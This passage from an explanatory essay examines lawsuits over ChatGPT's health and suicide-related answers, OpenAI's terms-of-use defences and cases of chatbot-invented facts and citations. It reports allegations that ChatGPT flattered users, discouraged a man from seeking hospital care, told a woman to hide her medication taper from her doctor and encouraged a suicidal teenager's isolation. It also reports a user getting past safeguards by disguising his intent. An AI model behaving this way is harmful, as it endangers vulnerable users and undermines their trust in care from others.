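The researchers ran a similar test with 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 per cent among 2023 models to 1.05 per cent among 2025 models. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave a disclaimer for 68.8 per cent of the X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A plain average of the four 2025 models is about 10 per cent, which would mean that disclaimers on images roughly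 halved.

The 0.97 per cent rate covers only answers that included a statement about the model's own limits. Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count sentences such as "I suggest you consult your physician", so the other 99 per cent of answers may still have included advice to see a doctor. That is reasonable for their purpose, but someone with chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance far more than to be told that they are talking to an AI. The researchers also used the developer interface, so they did not test any notices in the consumer apps. And they asked single questions, whereas many users come back to the same conversation for weeks.

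All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one of the most widely used, in February 2026. Pusateri says that newer versions are better at recognising when a user should seek professional care. If so, advice to seek that care, which matters most, may have become more common while formal disclaimers disappeared.

The researchers could not determine why disclaimers became less common, since developers don't publish how they build in such safety features. They found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. Developers may have decided that better models needed them less, or the disclaimers may have disappeared as a side effect of training models to sound helpful. Either way, the decline is evidence against the idea that providers plan to use warnings as a defence, since a company that wanted a record to show a jury would have kept a disclaimer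 in every answer.

### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

Under OpenAI's usage policies dated 29 October 2025, nobody could use ChatGPT or its other products for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a suitably qualified professional took part. The policies named law and medicine as examples. Users on X took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions.

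OpenAI executives replied that the models' behaviour had not changed and that ChatGPT could still give general medical and legal information, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October already contained the wording.

The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask for medical advice and that the rule was essentially OpenAI's attempt to limit its liability for the answers. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen partly defended this approach in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, saying people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

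It was unclear who could break the rule. If a woman types her age, her other medicines and her current dose into ChatGPT and asks how to lower the dose, she is in breach on a strict reading, because she is using the service for the provision of tailored medical advice with no doctor involved, even though OpenAI's model wrote the advice. On a looser reading, only people who provide advice to others can break the rule, such as a company that runs a diet clinic on OpenAI's models. The executives' assurance did not settle this, because they spoke of general information, while the rule banned tailored advice.

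The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026 and adopts the looser reading. It bans "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice of this kind without a licensed professional, and it forbids users to imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The ban no longer covers a patient asking about her own pills. OpenAI did not mention this change in the policy's changelog, where its note on the latest update covers training other models, protecting children and high-stakes uses.

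This is an improvement for users, and it weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wants them in breach. But the terms of use for individuals still ban using output about a person to make medical decisions that could affect that person. OpenAI probably had insurers and employers in mind, but read literally, the ban covers someone who asks about her own dose and acts on the answer.

### What an ordinary user would have to do

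On a strict reading, the October 2025 rule required users to involve a licensed professional whenever an answer became "tailored". A question about the side effects of a blood-pressure pill is general. Adding one's other medicines makes the question tailored, but it also makes the answer safer, because the model can then check for interactions. To comply without involving a professional, a user would have had to leave out the details a doctor would ask for first.

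The number of professionals needed is also unrealistic. If one in ten of the 40 million daily users wanted tailored advice and a doctor spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 333,000 hours a day, or a full day's work for nearly 42,000 doctors. Nobody expected users to consult a doctor this way, and those without a doctor could not have done so.

The other health rule in the current policy is much easier to follow. OpenAI bans the "automation of high-stakes actions" without human review, and medicine is on its list of sensitive areas. The policy does not require the reviewer to be a professional, so a patient who reads an answer and thinks about it before acting has arguably done the review herself. The rule therefore gives little protection to a patient who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

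### The pastor who stayed at home

Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. The allegations below come from his lawyers at the non-profit Tech Justice Law and two other organisations, who chose which of his many messages to quote. No court has tested these allegations.

Winters spent about two years going from doctor to doctor, who largely dismissed his symptoms, before he was diagnosed with gut and prostate conditions in 2024. He began using ChatGPT that June, at first for geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT told him when to seek medical attention and included a disclaimer about consulting a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked a fairly general question about a prostate test. ChatGPT asked whether the results were his own and offered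 to help develop a treatment plan for his symptoms.

According to Tech Justice Law, the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. If its account is right, that weakens a defence based on the terms, because ChatGPT itself moved Winters from general questions to tailored ones. Sharma and colleagues did not test long conversations, so they cannot confirm the pattern, but they suggested that researchers check whether a model's memory of a user reduces its safety messages.

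The complaint alleges that ChatGPT later diagnosed a nervous system disorder and recommended rest in a recliner. It allegedly told him that his dizzy spells would become serious only after eight to ten more. When church members urged him to go to hospital, ChatGPT answered that most people did not understand his recovery at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, ChatGPT called it minor. Hours later, on 13 July 2025, a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage caused by blood clots in the lungs, nearly killed him. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused it.

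Pusateri replied that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem and could keep people from useful tools. OpenAI had already acknowledged that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and had withdrawn the update.

OpenAI would struggle to argue misuse under California's strict test, since 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health every day. OpenAI also could not rely on the October 2025 wording, because Winters fell ill before it took effect.

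Comparative fault looks like a better argument for the company. Family and church members urged Winters to get help, but he stayed at home. A jury could count that against him without reading any terms of service, just as McGee's jury could blame McGee for looking for his phone. Winters's lawyers would answer that ChatGPT had been arguing against those people for weeks.

Winters wants damages and an independent safety audit of ChatGPT Health, with the rollout paused until the audit is done. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to make the chatbot end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. This would build the safeguard into the software, much as geofencing would have done on Card Sound Road. But it might be the wrong design, because someone alone with chest pain could lose their only source of advice to call an ambulance. Making the chatbot repeat that advice until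 the user acts seems safer.

### The woman who reduced her epilepsy medicine

On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in a California state court. Their central claim, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, is that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for coming off her medicine.

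Wan had taken lamotrigine, which prevents seizures, for several years. After learning that she was losing her job, she worried that trouble with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another and asked ChatGPT to help her lower the dose. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT wrote a schedule that took her off the drug in about 25 days and later sped it up. When she had seizures and other symptoms, it allegedly described them as part of her recovery. At one point it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

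She died on 12 February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her family says the lower dose contributed. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of such a death, but people who take their medicine as prescribed sometimes die this way too, so the recorded cause does not prove the family's claim.

OpenAI's changelog lists no revision between October 2025 and October 2026, so the ban on tailored advice was presumably in force when Wan died. On the strict reading, she broke it. The breach would be a serious one, since a neurologist who saw the schedule might well have stopped it. But if the family's account is right, OpenAI would be blaming her for not involving a doctor after its own product had advised her to keep the doctor out.

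WPXI cites a New York Times report that Wan asked ChatGPT at least 158 times about her concerns with the reduction. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but most of the time it did not. Lawyers for OpenAI and for the family can therefore both quote the chat logs to support their case.

The 158 questions also show that Wan kept checking ChatGPT's advice, so she was not careless in the ordinary sense, but she checked it by asking ChatGPT. A clause telling users to verify answers is useful only if they check against an independent source, which is easy to forget when a fluent chatbot answers at any hour.

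### Whether direct answers do more good than harm

A provider can defend leaving out disclaimers by saying that people stop reading a notice that appears on every answer, as they do with other product warnings. Suppose one health question in 100 comes from someone who needs a doctor that day. If the chatbot warns all 100 users, one warning in 100 matters. If it warns only five, including the one who needs a doctor, one warning in five matters, and a user has much more reason to take it seriously.

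Sharma and colleagues recommend that every medical answer carry a disclaimer and that the disclaimer reflect the severity of the case. Matching disclaimers to severity is the better half of the recommendation, and their results suggest that it is achievable. The models gave significantly more disclaimers on high-risk images than on low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 52 per cent of the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34 per cent of mammograms overall.

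Providers can also say that direct answers help people who have no doctor, or whose doctors have not helped. Winters was in that position when he started. Lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots do harm, because people don't sue over advice that worked. Even if ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to only one in a million of its daily health users, that would be 40 people a day, and some of them would sue. A product that did far more good than harm could therefore still face a steady stream of lawsuits.

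This argument is a good reason to let chatbots answer health questions, but it is difficult to reconcile with the terms. A person without a doctor can only use ChatGPT's medical advice as a substitute for a doctor's. If OpenAI counts helping such people as a benefit, it is hard to see how the company can also blame them for ignoring the rule that the advice "should never be used" that way.

It also does not answer the most serious allegations, that ChatGPT told Winters his symptoms did not yet warrant seeing a doctor and told Wan to hide her plan from her doctor. A chatbot can answer a question directly and still recognise when to send the user to hospital. Winters's complaint cites early research finding that ChatGPT products often miss emergencies, while Pusateri says newer versions do better. OpenAI could support his claim by publishing how often each model sends users with dangerous symptoms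 to a doctor, including users who have been talking to it for months.

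## OpenAI's terms-of-use defence in Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the Winters lawsuit partly by pointing to the terms of service. Eight months earlier, in a case about the death of a 16-year-old, the company's lawyers had cited the terms in their formal answer to the court. Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. (In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988.)

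### The parents' claims

According to the parents' *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged those thoughts, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family. When he wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him, it allegedly urged him not to let that happen. OpenAI says the parents quoted the chats selectively, and no jury has heard the evidence.

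The parents make seven claims. Four allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively or failed to warn of its dangers, with each allegation made under both strict product liability and negligence. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. The fifth claim relies on California's unfair competition law. The sixth, for wrongful death, covers the parents' own loss, and the seventh, a "survival action", continues the claims Adam could have brought himself. The terms of use that Adam accepted are more likely to limit his claims than his parents'.

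The design-defect theory rests on OpenAI's decisions rather than on any single bad answer. The parents say that from July 2022 to May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted or encouraged self-harm. OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Under the new rule, when users discussed suicide, the model was to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. OpenAI still instructed ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm, so the answers the parents complain about would also have broken OpenAI's own rules for ChatGPT.

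The parents add that OpenAI turned on ChatGPT's memory of past conversations by default and built GPT-4o to flatter its users, and that both kept Adam talking. They argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide, since it would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book.

Some of the parents' best evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, a document OpenAI published with GPT-5 suggests that GPT-4o got a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. The tests may have differed in other ways, so length alone may not explain the gap. But Daily Journal reported that on the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards can "degrade" during long exchanges.

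The argument about the February change is weaker. The parents say Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and they blame the new instructions. However, a boy whose condition was getting worse might have turned to ChatGPT more often anyway. OpenAI's records could help settle this, because if the new instructions lengthened conversations about suicide, they should have done so for many users at about the same time.

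### What OpenAI pleaded

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that if anything could be called a cause of Adam's death, it was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*).

Defendants routinely plead every defence they might want, because they can lose the ones they leave out, so the list doesn't show which argument OpenAI would rely on at trial. But calling the use "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the answer, where OpenAI points out that its terms prohibited that use. A company that bans a use by name has foreseen it, which makes California's strict misuse test even harder for OpenAI to meet.

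Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* lists three rules that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking: no use under 18 without a parent's permission, no use for self-harm, and no bypassing of safeguards. OpenAI also cited a term under which users promise not to rely on output as a "sole source of truth or factual information".

### A parent's permission

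The age rule required Adam to ask his parents for permission. Unlike most of the rules in this case, it is easy to follow, even for a teenager in distress, but a teenager can easily ignore it if nobody checks.

OpenAI was in a good position to ask a parent to confirm Adam's account, particularly since he had a paid subscription. It did not introduce parental controls until September 2025, five months after his death, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Its age checks are still in dispute. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits by eight states that accuse the company of collecting children's data without taking proper steps to find out which users are children.

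Adam's lack of parental permission has little to do with the cause of his death. If his parents had agreed, they would probably have thought they were approving a homework tool, and the conversations could have gone exactly the same way without his breaking the rule. If they had refused, he might never have had the conversations. But an unlicensed driver who is hit while waiting at a red light would also have avoided the crash by staying home, and few people would say that the missing licence caused it.

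The age rule also creates a problem for OpenAI's other terms, because California law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and lets their heirs do so if they die. If the Raines can cancel Adam's agreement, OpenAI could no longer rely on its terms and would need defences that don't depend on a contract, such as comparative fault.

### Getting round the safeguards

OpenAI told the court that Adam repeatedly bypassed ChatGPT's safety measures, which its terms forbid, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the allegation that he did so by disguising his intentions.

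Adam could have complied by being honest about why he was asking, but this is hard, because people who are thinking about suicide often hide it, even from people who love them. The rule against bypassing safeguards is also vague. Someone who rewords a question after a refusal might only be clarifying it, and it is unclear which wording would put them in breach.

Bypassing the safeguards is nevertheless the breach that helps OpenAI most on causation. If the safeguards would have withheld an answer and Adam got it by giving a false reason, his breach helped cause his harm. Steven Iliades's breach contributed to his injury in much the same way when he leaned in behind the light curtain on his press.

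The parents have three replies. First, a safeguard is weak if a distressed teenager can defeat it by giving a false reason, and OpenAI had allegedly told the model to "assume best intentions". Second, OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can fail in long conversations, which requires no trick by the user. Third, the complaint alleges that Adam admitted what he was planning in his last conversation, and that ChatGPT replied that it knew what he was asking but did not end the conversation.

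The transcripts should show which harmful answers ChatGPT gave after Adam disguised his purpose and which it gave when he had not. A jury could then hold him partly responsible for the first group but not the second. Counting the times he bypassed a safeguard would not separate the two groups.

### The promise about a "sole source of truth"

Booth reports that OpenAI cited this promise as part of a provision limiting its liability. According to Storyboard18, the company also pointed to an FAQ page that advises users to verify ChatGPT's output. Adam could have complied by checking what ChatGPT told him against another source.

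OpenAI would find a breach hard to prove, because its records do not show what a user read or whom he talked to offline. Its own pleading also weakens its claim of breach. Claims Journal (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that Adam told ChatGPT he had "repeatedly reached out to people, including trusted persons in his life", and that they ignored him. If that is true, he was not relying on ChatGPT alone. His parents allege that ChatGPT was meanwhile discouraging him from confiding in his family.

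Even if Adam broke his promise to verify ChatGPT's output, it is hard to see how the breach contributed to his death. Verification protects users from false statements, but his parents' main complaint is not that ChatGPT got its facts wrong, and accurate information about suicide can be as dangerous as inaccurate information. Carefully verifying what he read would have kept Adam's promise without making him safer.

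The provision could still limit damages. If a cap like the one in OpenAI's current terms applied to Adam and a court enforced it, the survival action could be worth a few hundred dollars at most. OpenAI would find it much harder to apply the cap to the parents' own claim.

### The ban on use for self-harm

PC Gamer reports that OpenAI argued users must comply with its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Booth describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on asking for advice about self-harm.

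On the narrower reading, users comply by not asking ChatGPT to help them hurt themselves. But the users most likely to ask are those whose judgment is failing, and anyone who could reliably decide not to ask would already be in less danger. On the broader reading, even someone who writes "I keep thinking about suicide, what should I do?" is in breach. They could comply only by saying nothing, even though, if the complaint is right, OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to make such users feel heard.

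This breach was the one most visible to OpenAI. By March 2025, according to the complaint, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past 2 a.m., and two thirds of his conversations touched on mental health. ChatGPT correctly identified injuries in photographs he uploaded, but OpenAI's own moderation tool gave the last photograph he sent a score of zero for self-harm risk. OpenAI could have enforced the rule at least some of the time by making ChatGPT refuse or by sending the conversation to a human reviewer.

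Unlike the missing permission, this breach is plainly connected to the death, but the connection is circular. Anyone who dies by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT will have broken the rule, at least on its broader reading, so OpenAI can point to a breach in every such case. A jury would learn from the breach only that the user was suicidal, which it already knew.

The rule on suicide matters more than the others in this case because it forbids the conversations in which a vulnerable person most needs protection. A ban on writing malware is aimed at people who choose to harm others, but a person at risk of suicide is the one the safeguards are supposed to help. Each time they mention suicide, they break the rule and give OpenAI another chance to help. A longer crisis therefore gives OpenAI more breaches to cite and the parents more evidence that the company had reason to act.

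Some American courts have refused to let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for an act that the hospital had a duty to prevent. A chatbot company does not admit its users as patients, so the Raines would have to persuade the court that OpenAI owed a comparable duty. OpenAI's instructions on how ChatGPT should treat suicidal users would help them, because by writing those instructions OpenAI accepted at least some part in the users' care.

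### Whether the ban lets OpenAI protect people

A reasonable argument for the ban is that it protects suicidal users by giving OpenAI grounds to refuse a request, end a conversation or close an account. It would also be strange for a company's rules to permit self-harm.

OpenAI has little need of the rule to suspend users or refuse requests. Its terms already let it suspend anyone whose use could cause risk or harm, and it can make its own model refuse a request without a user's promise. It did not suspend Adam, and according to the complaint, its systems never stopped any of his conversations.

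OpenAI said in an August 2025 blog post that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of the company's safety team had said that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep talking to people who discuss suicide while directing them to helplines, because they find being cut off jarring.

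These may be good decisions, because a lonely person who gets a refusal in the middle of the night may have nobody else to talk to. Matthew Raine disagrees where children are concerned, and argued in written answers to the US Senate that ChatGPT should never discuss self-harm with minors (Raine, 2025). Knowing which policy saves more lives would take evidence comparing what happens to people after a refusal with what happens to those who keep talking.

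But OpenAI's reasons for continuing the conversation undercut the argument for the ban. If the company thinks that closing the account of someone in crisis would do harm, it will rarely want to enforce the rule while that person is alive, but its lawyers can still invoke it after the person dies.

The intervention argument is stronger when a user threatens someone else. Locking an account can protect a third person from its owner, but it is much less clear that it protects the owner from himself. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and that he had used it to harass her. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated his account and that staff then restored it. A judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker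 to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

OpenAI's newer measures don't depend on a ban. Parents who use its parental controls now receive safety notifications about their teenagers, and in February 2026 the company said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for it to alert. A policy could tell users that OpenAI may interrupt a conversation about suicide and contact someone, and could prohibit only encouraging other people to harm themselves. That would allow the same interventions without putting the person in crisis in breach.

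### OpenAI's other arguments

Besides citing its terms, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, Claims Journal reports. This is a serious answer to the claim that nobody warned him, and it makes ChatGPT harder to portray as simply indifferent.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how often Adam needed one. According to the complaint, he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, most of which may have had nothing to do with suicide. A hundred referrals could mean that ChatGPT responded properly to most of his dangerous messages, or that it missed the great majority. It would be more useful to know what share of the messages mentioning self-harm led to a referral, and what else those answers said, since a hotline number does little good if the same answer also supplies dangerous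 information.

The referrals also show that the system detected a risk more than 100 times, so the parents can use them against OpenAI. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case used George McGee's 23 strikeouts against Tesla in much the same way.

OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that for years before using it, he had had several significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts. This could be the company's strongest argument on causation, because he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But a death can have several causes, and people with a long history of suicidal thoughts usually survive, so the parents can argue that ChatGPT made the difference. OpenAI would reply that his condition would have worsened even without it. Expert witnesses will probably disagree, and a jury may assign percentages of responsibility, as the jury in the Key Largo case did.

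Third, OpenAI argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted the chats selectively, leaving out context. It said it had submitted the transcripts under seal to limit the publication of sensitive material, and added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Until the court decides what to release, outsiders cannot check the 100 referrals or the family's quotations against the full record. It is fair for OpenAI to ask that the whole record be considered, and that record would also show how often its safeguards failed.

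AI companies may also try to use Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defence in cases like this one, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This US law protects websites from liability for content that other people post. The defence is hard to use here because ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's model. A company could argue that the model only recombines what users type and what other people have written, but that is very different from hosting someone else's post. Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by challenging design features, such as memory and the lack of a cut-off, instead of particular messages.

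According to National Law Review, OpenAI's filings in the coordinated cases also call ChatGPT "a software-based service" and not a product. If a court agreed, the parents would lose their strict-liability claims but keep their negligence claims. The misuse defence, which comes from product-liability law, would matter less, and OpenAI's lawyers would be more likely to present Adam's breaches of the terms as comparative fault.

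In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about another teenager's suicide, a federal judge sided with the plaintiffs at an early stage in 2025, treating the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on specific design features. The Raines take the same approach. Unlike plaintiffs in cases about presses and cars, they face the problem that engineers cannot trace a language model's answer to a particular line of code. They can partly avoid this by focusing on decisions that OpenAI's staff wrote down, such as the change to the refusal rule.

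The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Claims Journal, he said OpenAI was arguing that Adam broke its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". His point is overstated for the bypass rule, because OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to be tricked. His case is much better on the self-harm rule, since the instructions quoted in the complaint told the model to continue the kind of conversation that the usage policy banned.

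### The coordinated cases

The court has not yet had to choose between these accounts. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others for joint handling before trial, under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP No. 5431. Plaintiffs in seven other cases had asked for this, and OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it.

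The order halted all twelve cases and barred further challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over. Such challenges could have produced an early ruling on whether the terms of use are a valid defence. OpenAI had already asked for a stay, but the order made that request unnecessary, so the judge removed it from the calendar.

Coordination could let one judge decide for all eight cases covered by the petition whether a sentence in a usage policy can support a misuse defence. The petition predicted that OpenAI would raise the same defences in each case. The facts would still differ, which matters because the parental-permission rule applies only to minors and the bypass rule is relevant only if the user disguised their intentions.

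OpenAI might first have to show that users had proper notice of the terms. In a privacy case about xAI's chatbot Grok, a federal judge in California found that the sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of terms requiring users to sue in Texas (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). That ruling does not bind the judge in the OpenAI cases, and ChatGPT's screens may be clearer. But a company will find it difficult to blame a user for breaking a rule if it cannot show that the user saw the rules.

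Bernard and Hendrix report that on 14 October 2026 Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco, after about a dozen earlier ones in California, and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. One is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (KQED, 1 December 2026) describes families still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

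As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the terms-of-use defence, and the Raines' case appears to have no trial date.

The terms will be less useful against some of OpenAI's other opponents. National Law Review mentions a suit over a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. That claim does not depend on the victim having used ChatGPT. The eight states that sued in October mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state that accuses a company of misleading parents has not agreed to its terms of use, and a teenager's breach of those terms does not make the company's safety claims any more accurate.

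## Warnings to check what a language model says

Two years before OpenAI accused Adam Raine of relying on ChatGPT as a sole source of truth, it made a similar argument in a Georgia defamation case. OpenAI won that case, which concerned a journalist who had checked what ChatGPT told him.

### A false summary that its reader did not believe

In 2023 Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) reports that several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI.

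In a motion to dismiss the libel suit, OpenAI (2023) said Riehl had intentionally misused the tool "in violation of its terms of use". It also claimed that nearly everyone agrees responsible users check output before using or sharing it, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules*. The judge let the case go ahead in January 2024.

OpenAI then asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that no reasonable person could take the summary as fact because disclaimers appear throughout its site. The think tank AEI objected that this amounts to asking users to treat ChatGPT's output as fiction. OpenAI would have trouble reconciling that argument with its claims that ChatGPT is useful for research.

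The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes much of the reasoning. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the summary without trying to verify it, because Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had received repeated disclaimers. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, since a company is not negligent merely because it knows its product can make mistakes. Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

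The standing disclaimers may have mattered less than the other things Riehl knew. He knew ChatGPT's training data ended before the lawsuit was filed. ChatGPT had also responded that it could not open the link he gave it, as AEI notes in another commentary. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he established the truth with an hour and a half of further research. Goldman thinks the claim was too weak to be much guide to later cases, but points out that if disclaimers alone could defeat a defamation claim, nobody could win one over a chatbot's answer.

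The disclaimers counted against Walters even though he did not receive them. A false accusation harms someone through the people who believe it, so a warning that keeps the reader from believing it also protects the person accused. The passer-by hit by the builder's beam, by contrast, would be hurt whatever the builder had read. But if Riehl had believed the summary and published it, the warning would not have protected Walters's reputation.

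### A passenger who took the chatbot at its word

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver, and its chatbot said a traveller could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare both ways, about 1,630 Canadian dollars, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

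The ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website. The chatbot's answer linked to that page, so checking would have taken one click and a minute's reading.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

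Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada that day to ask how large the discount would be. There was no evidence that the representative mentioned whether Moffatt could apply after flying. A customer can therefore make a reasonable effort and still miss the one fact that matters, because nothing in the answer shows that it needs checking.

The decision is a limited precedent. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not file a copy of them, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. He did not discuss any warning on the chatbot. A company that displayed one prominently might have a stronger defence, although it would still have to explain why the customer should trust one of its pages over another.

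### Lawyers and invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an alleged injury on a flight. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research the reply to a motion, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply after reading it only for style. Judge P. Kevin Castel of the Southern District of New York imposed sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself, but that existing rules gave lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings.

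Schwartz testified that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". If so, a clear warning might have helped him. But he had also searched for one of the decisions without finding it, and he submitted it to the court without saying so. After Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not locate the cases, Judge Castel ordered copies, and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He noted that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted early what they had done.

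The duty they broke was owed to the court under the federal rules of procedure, so Castel did not need OpenAI's terms. That duty is also much older than ChatGPT. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* makes this point about a later case, *LeTennier*, in which a lawyer's appeal papers contained 23 fake citations. He told the court that 90 per cent of his citations were accurate, and it sanctioned him $5,000 for the fakes.

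Both checks would have been quick, so effort does not explain why the courts excused Moffatt from checking and punished Schwartz. Schwartz knew of free websites, independent of ChatGPT, where he could look up a citation. He also knew from his training that a judge would rely on what he filed. Moffatt had no special knowledge, and could only have compared Air Canada's statements with one another. Riehl had good reasons for doubt before he started checking.

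Sanctioning a lawyer for failing the court does not settle whether the AI provider shares the blame, and nobody asked the judges in these cases to decide that. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) argues that every institutional response in Canada has targeted the users and left out the companies whose products generated the fake cases. The lawyers had far more control than the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, because they could have found the problem by looking up the citation, but a provider could also look it up before showing it to the lawyer.

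### How many courts have found fake citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, started a database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, in 2025. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

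Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that most of the people caught were representing themselves. In October, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries and counted 885 involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

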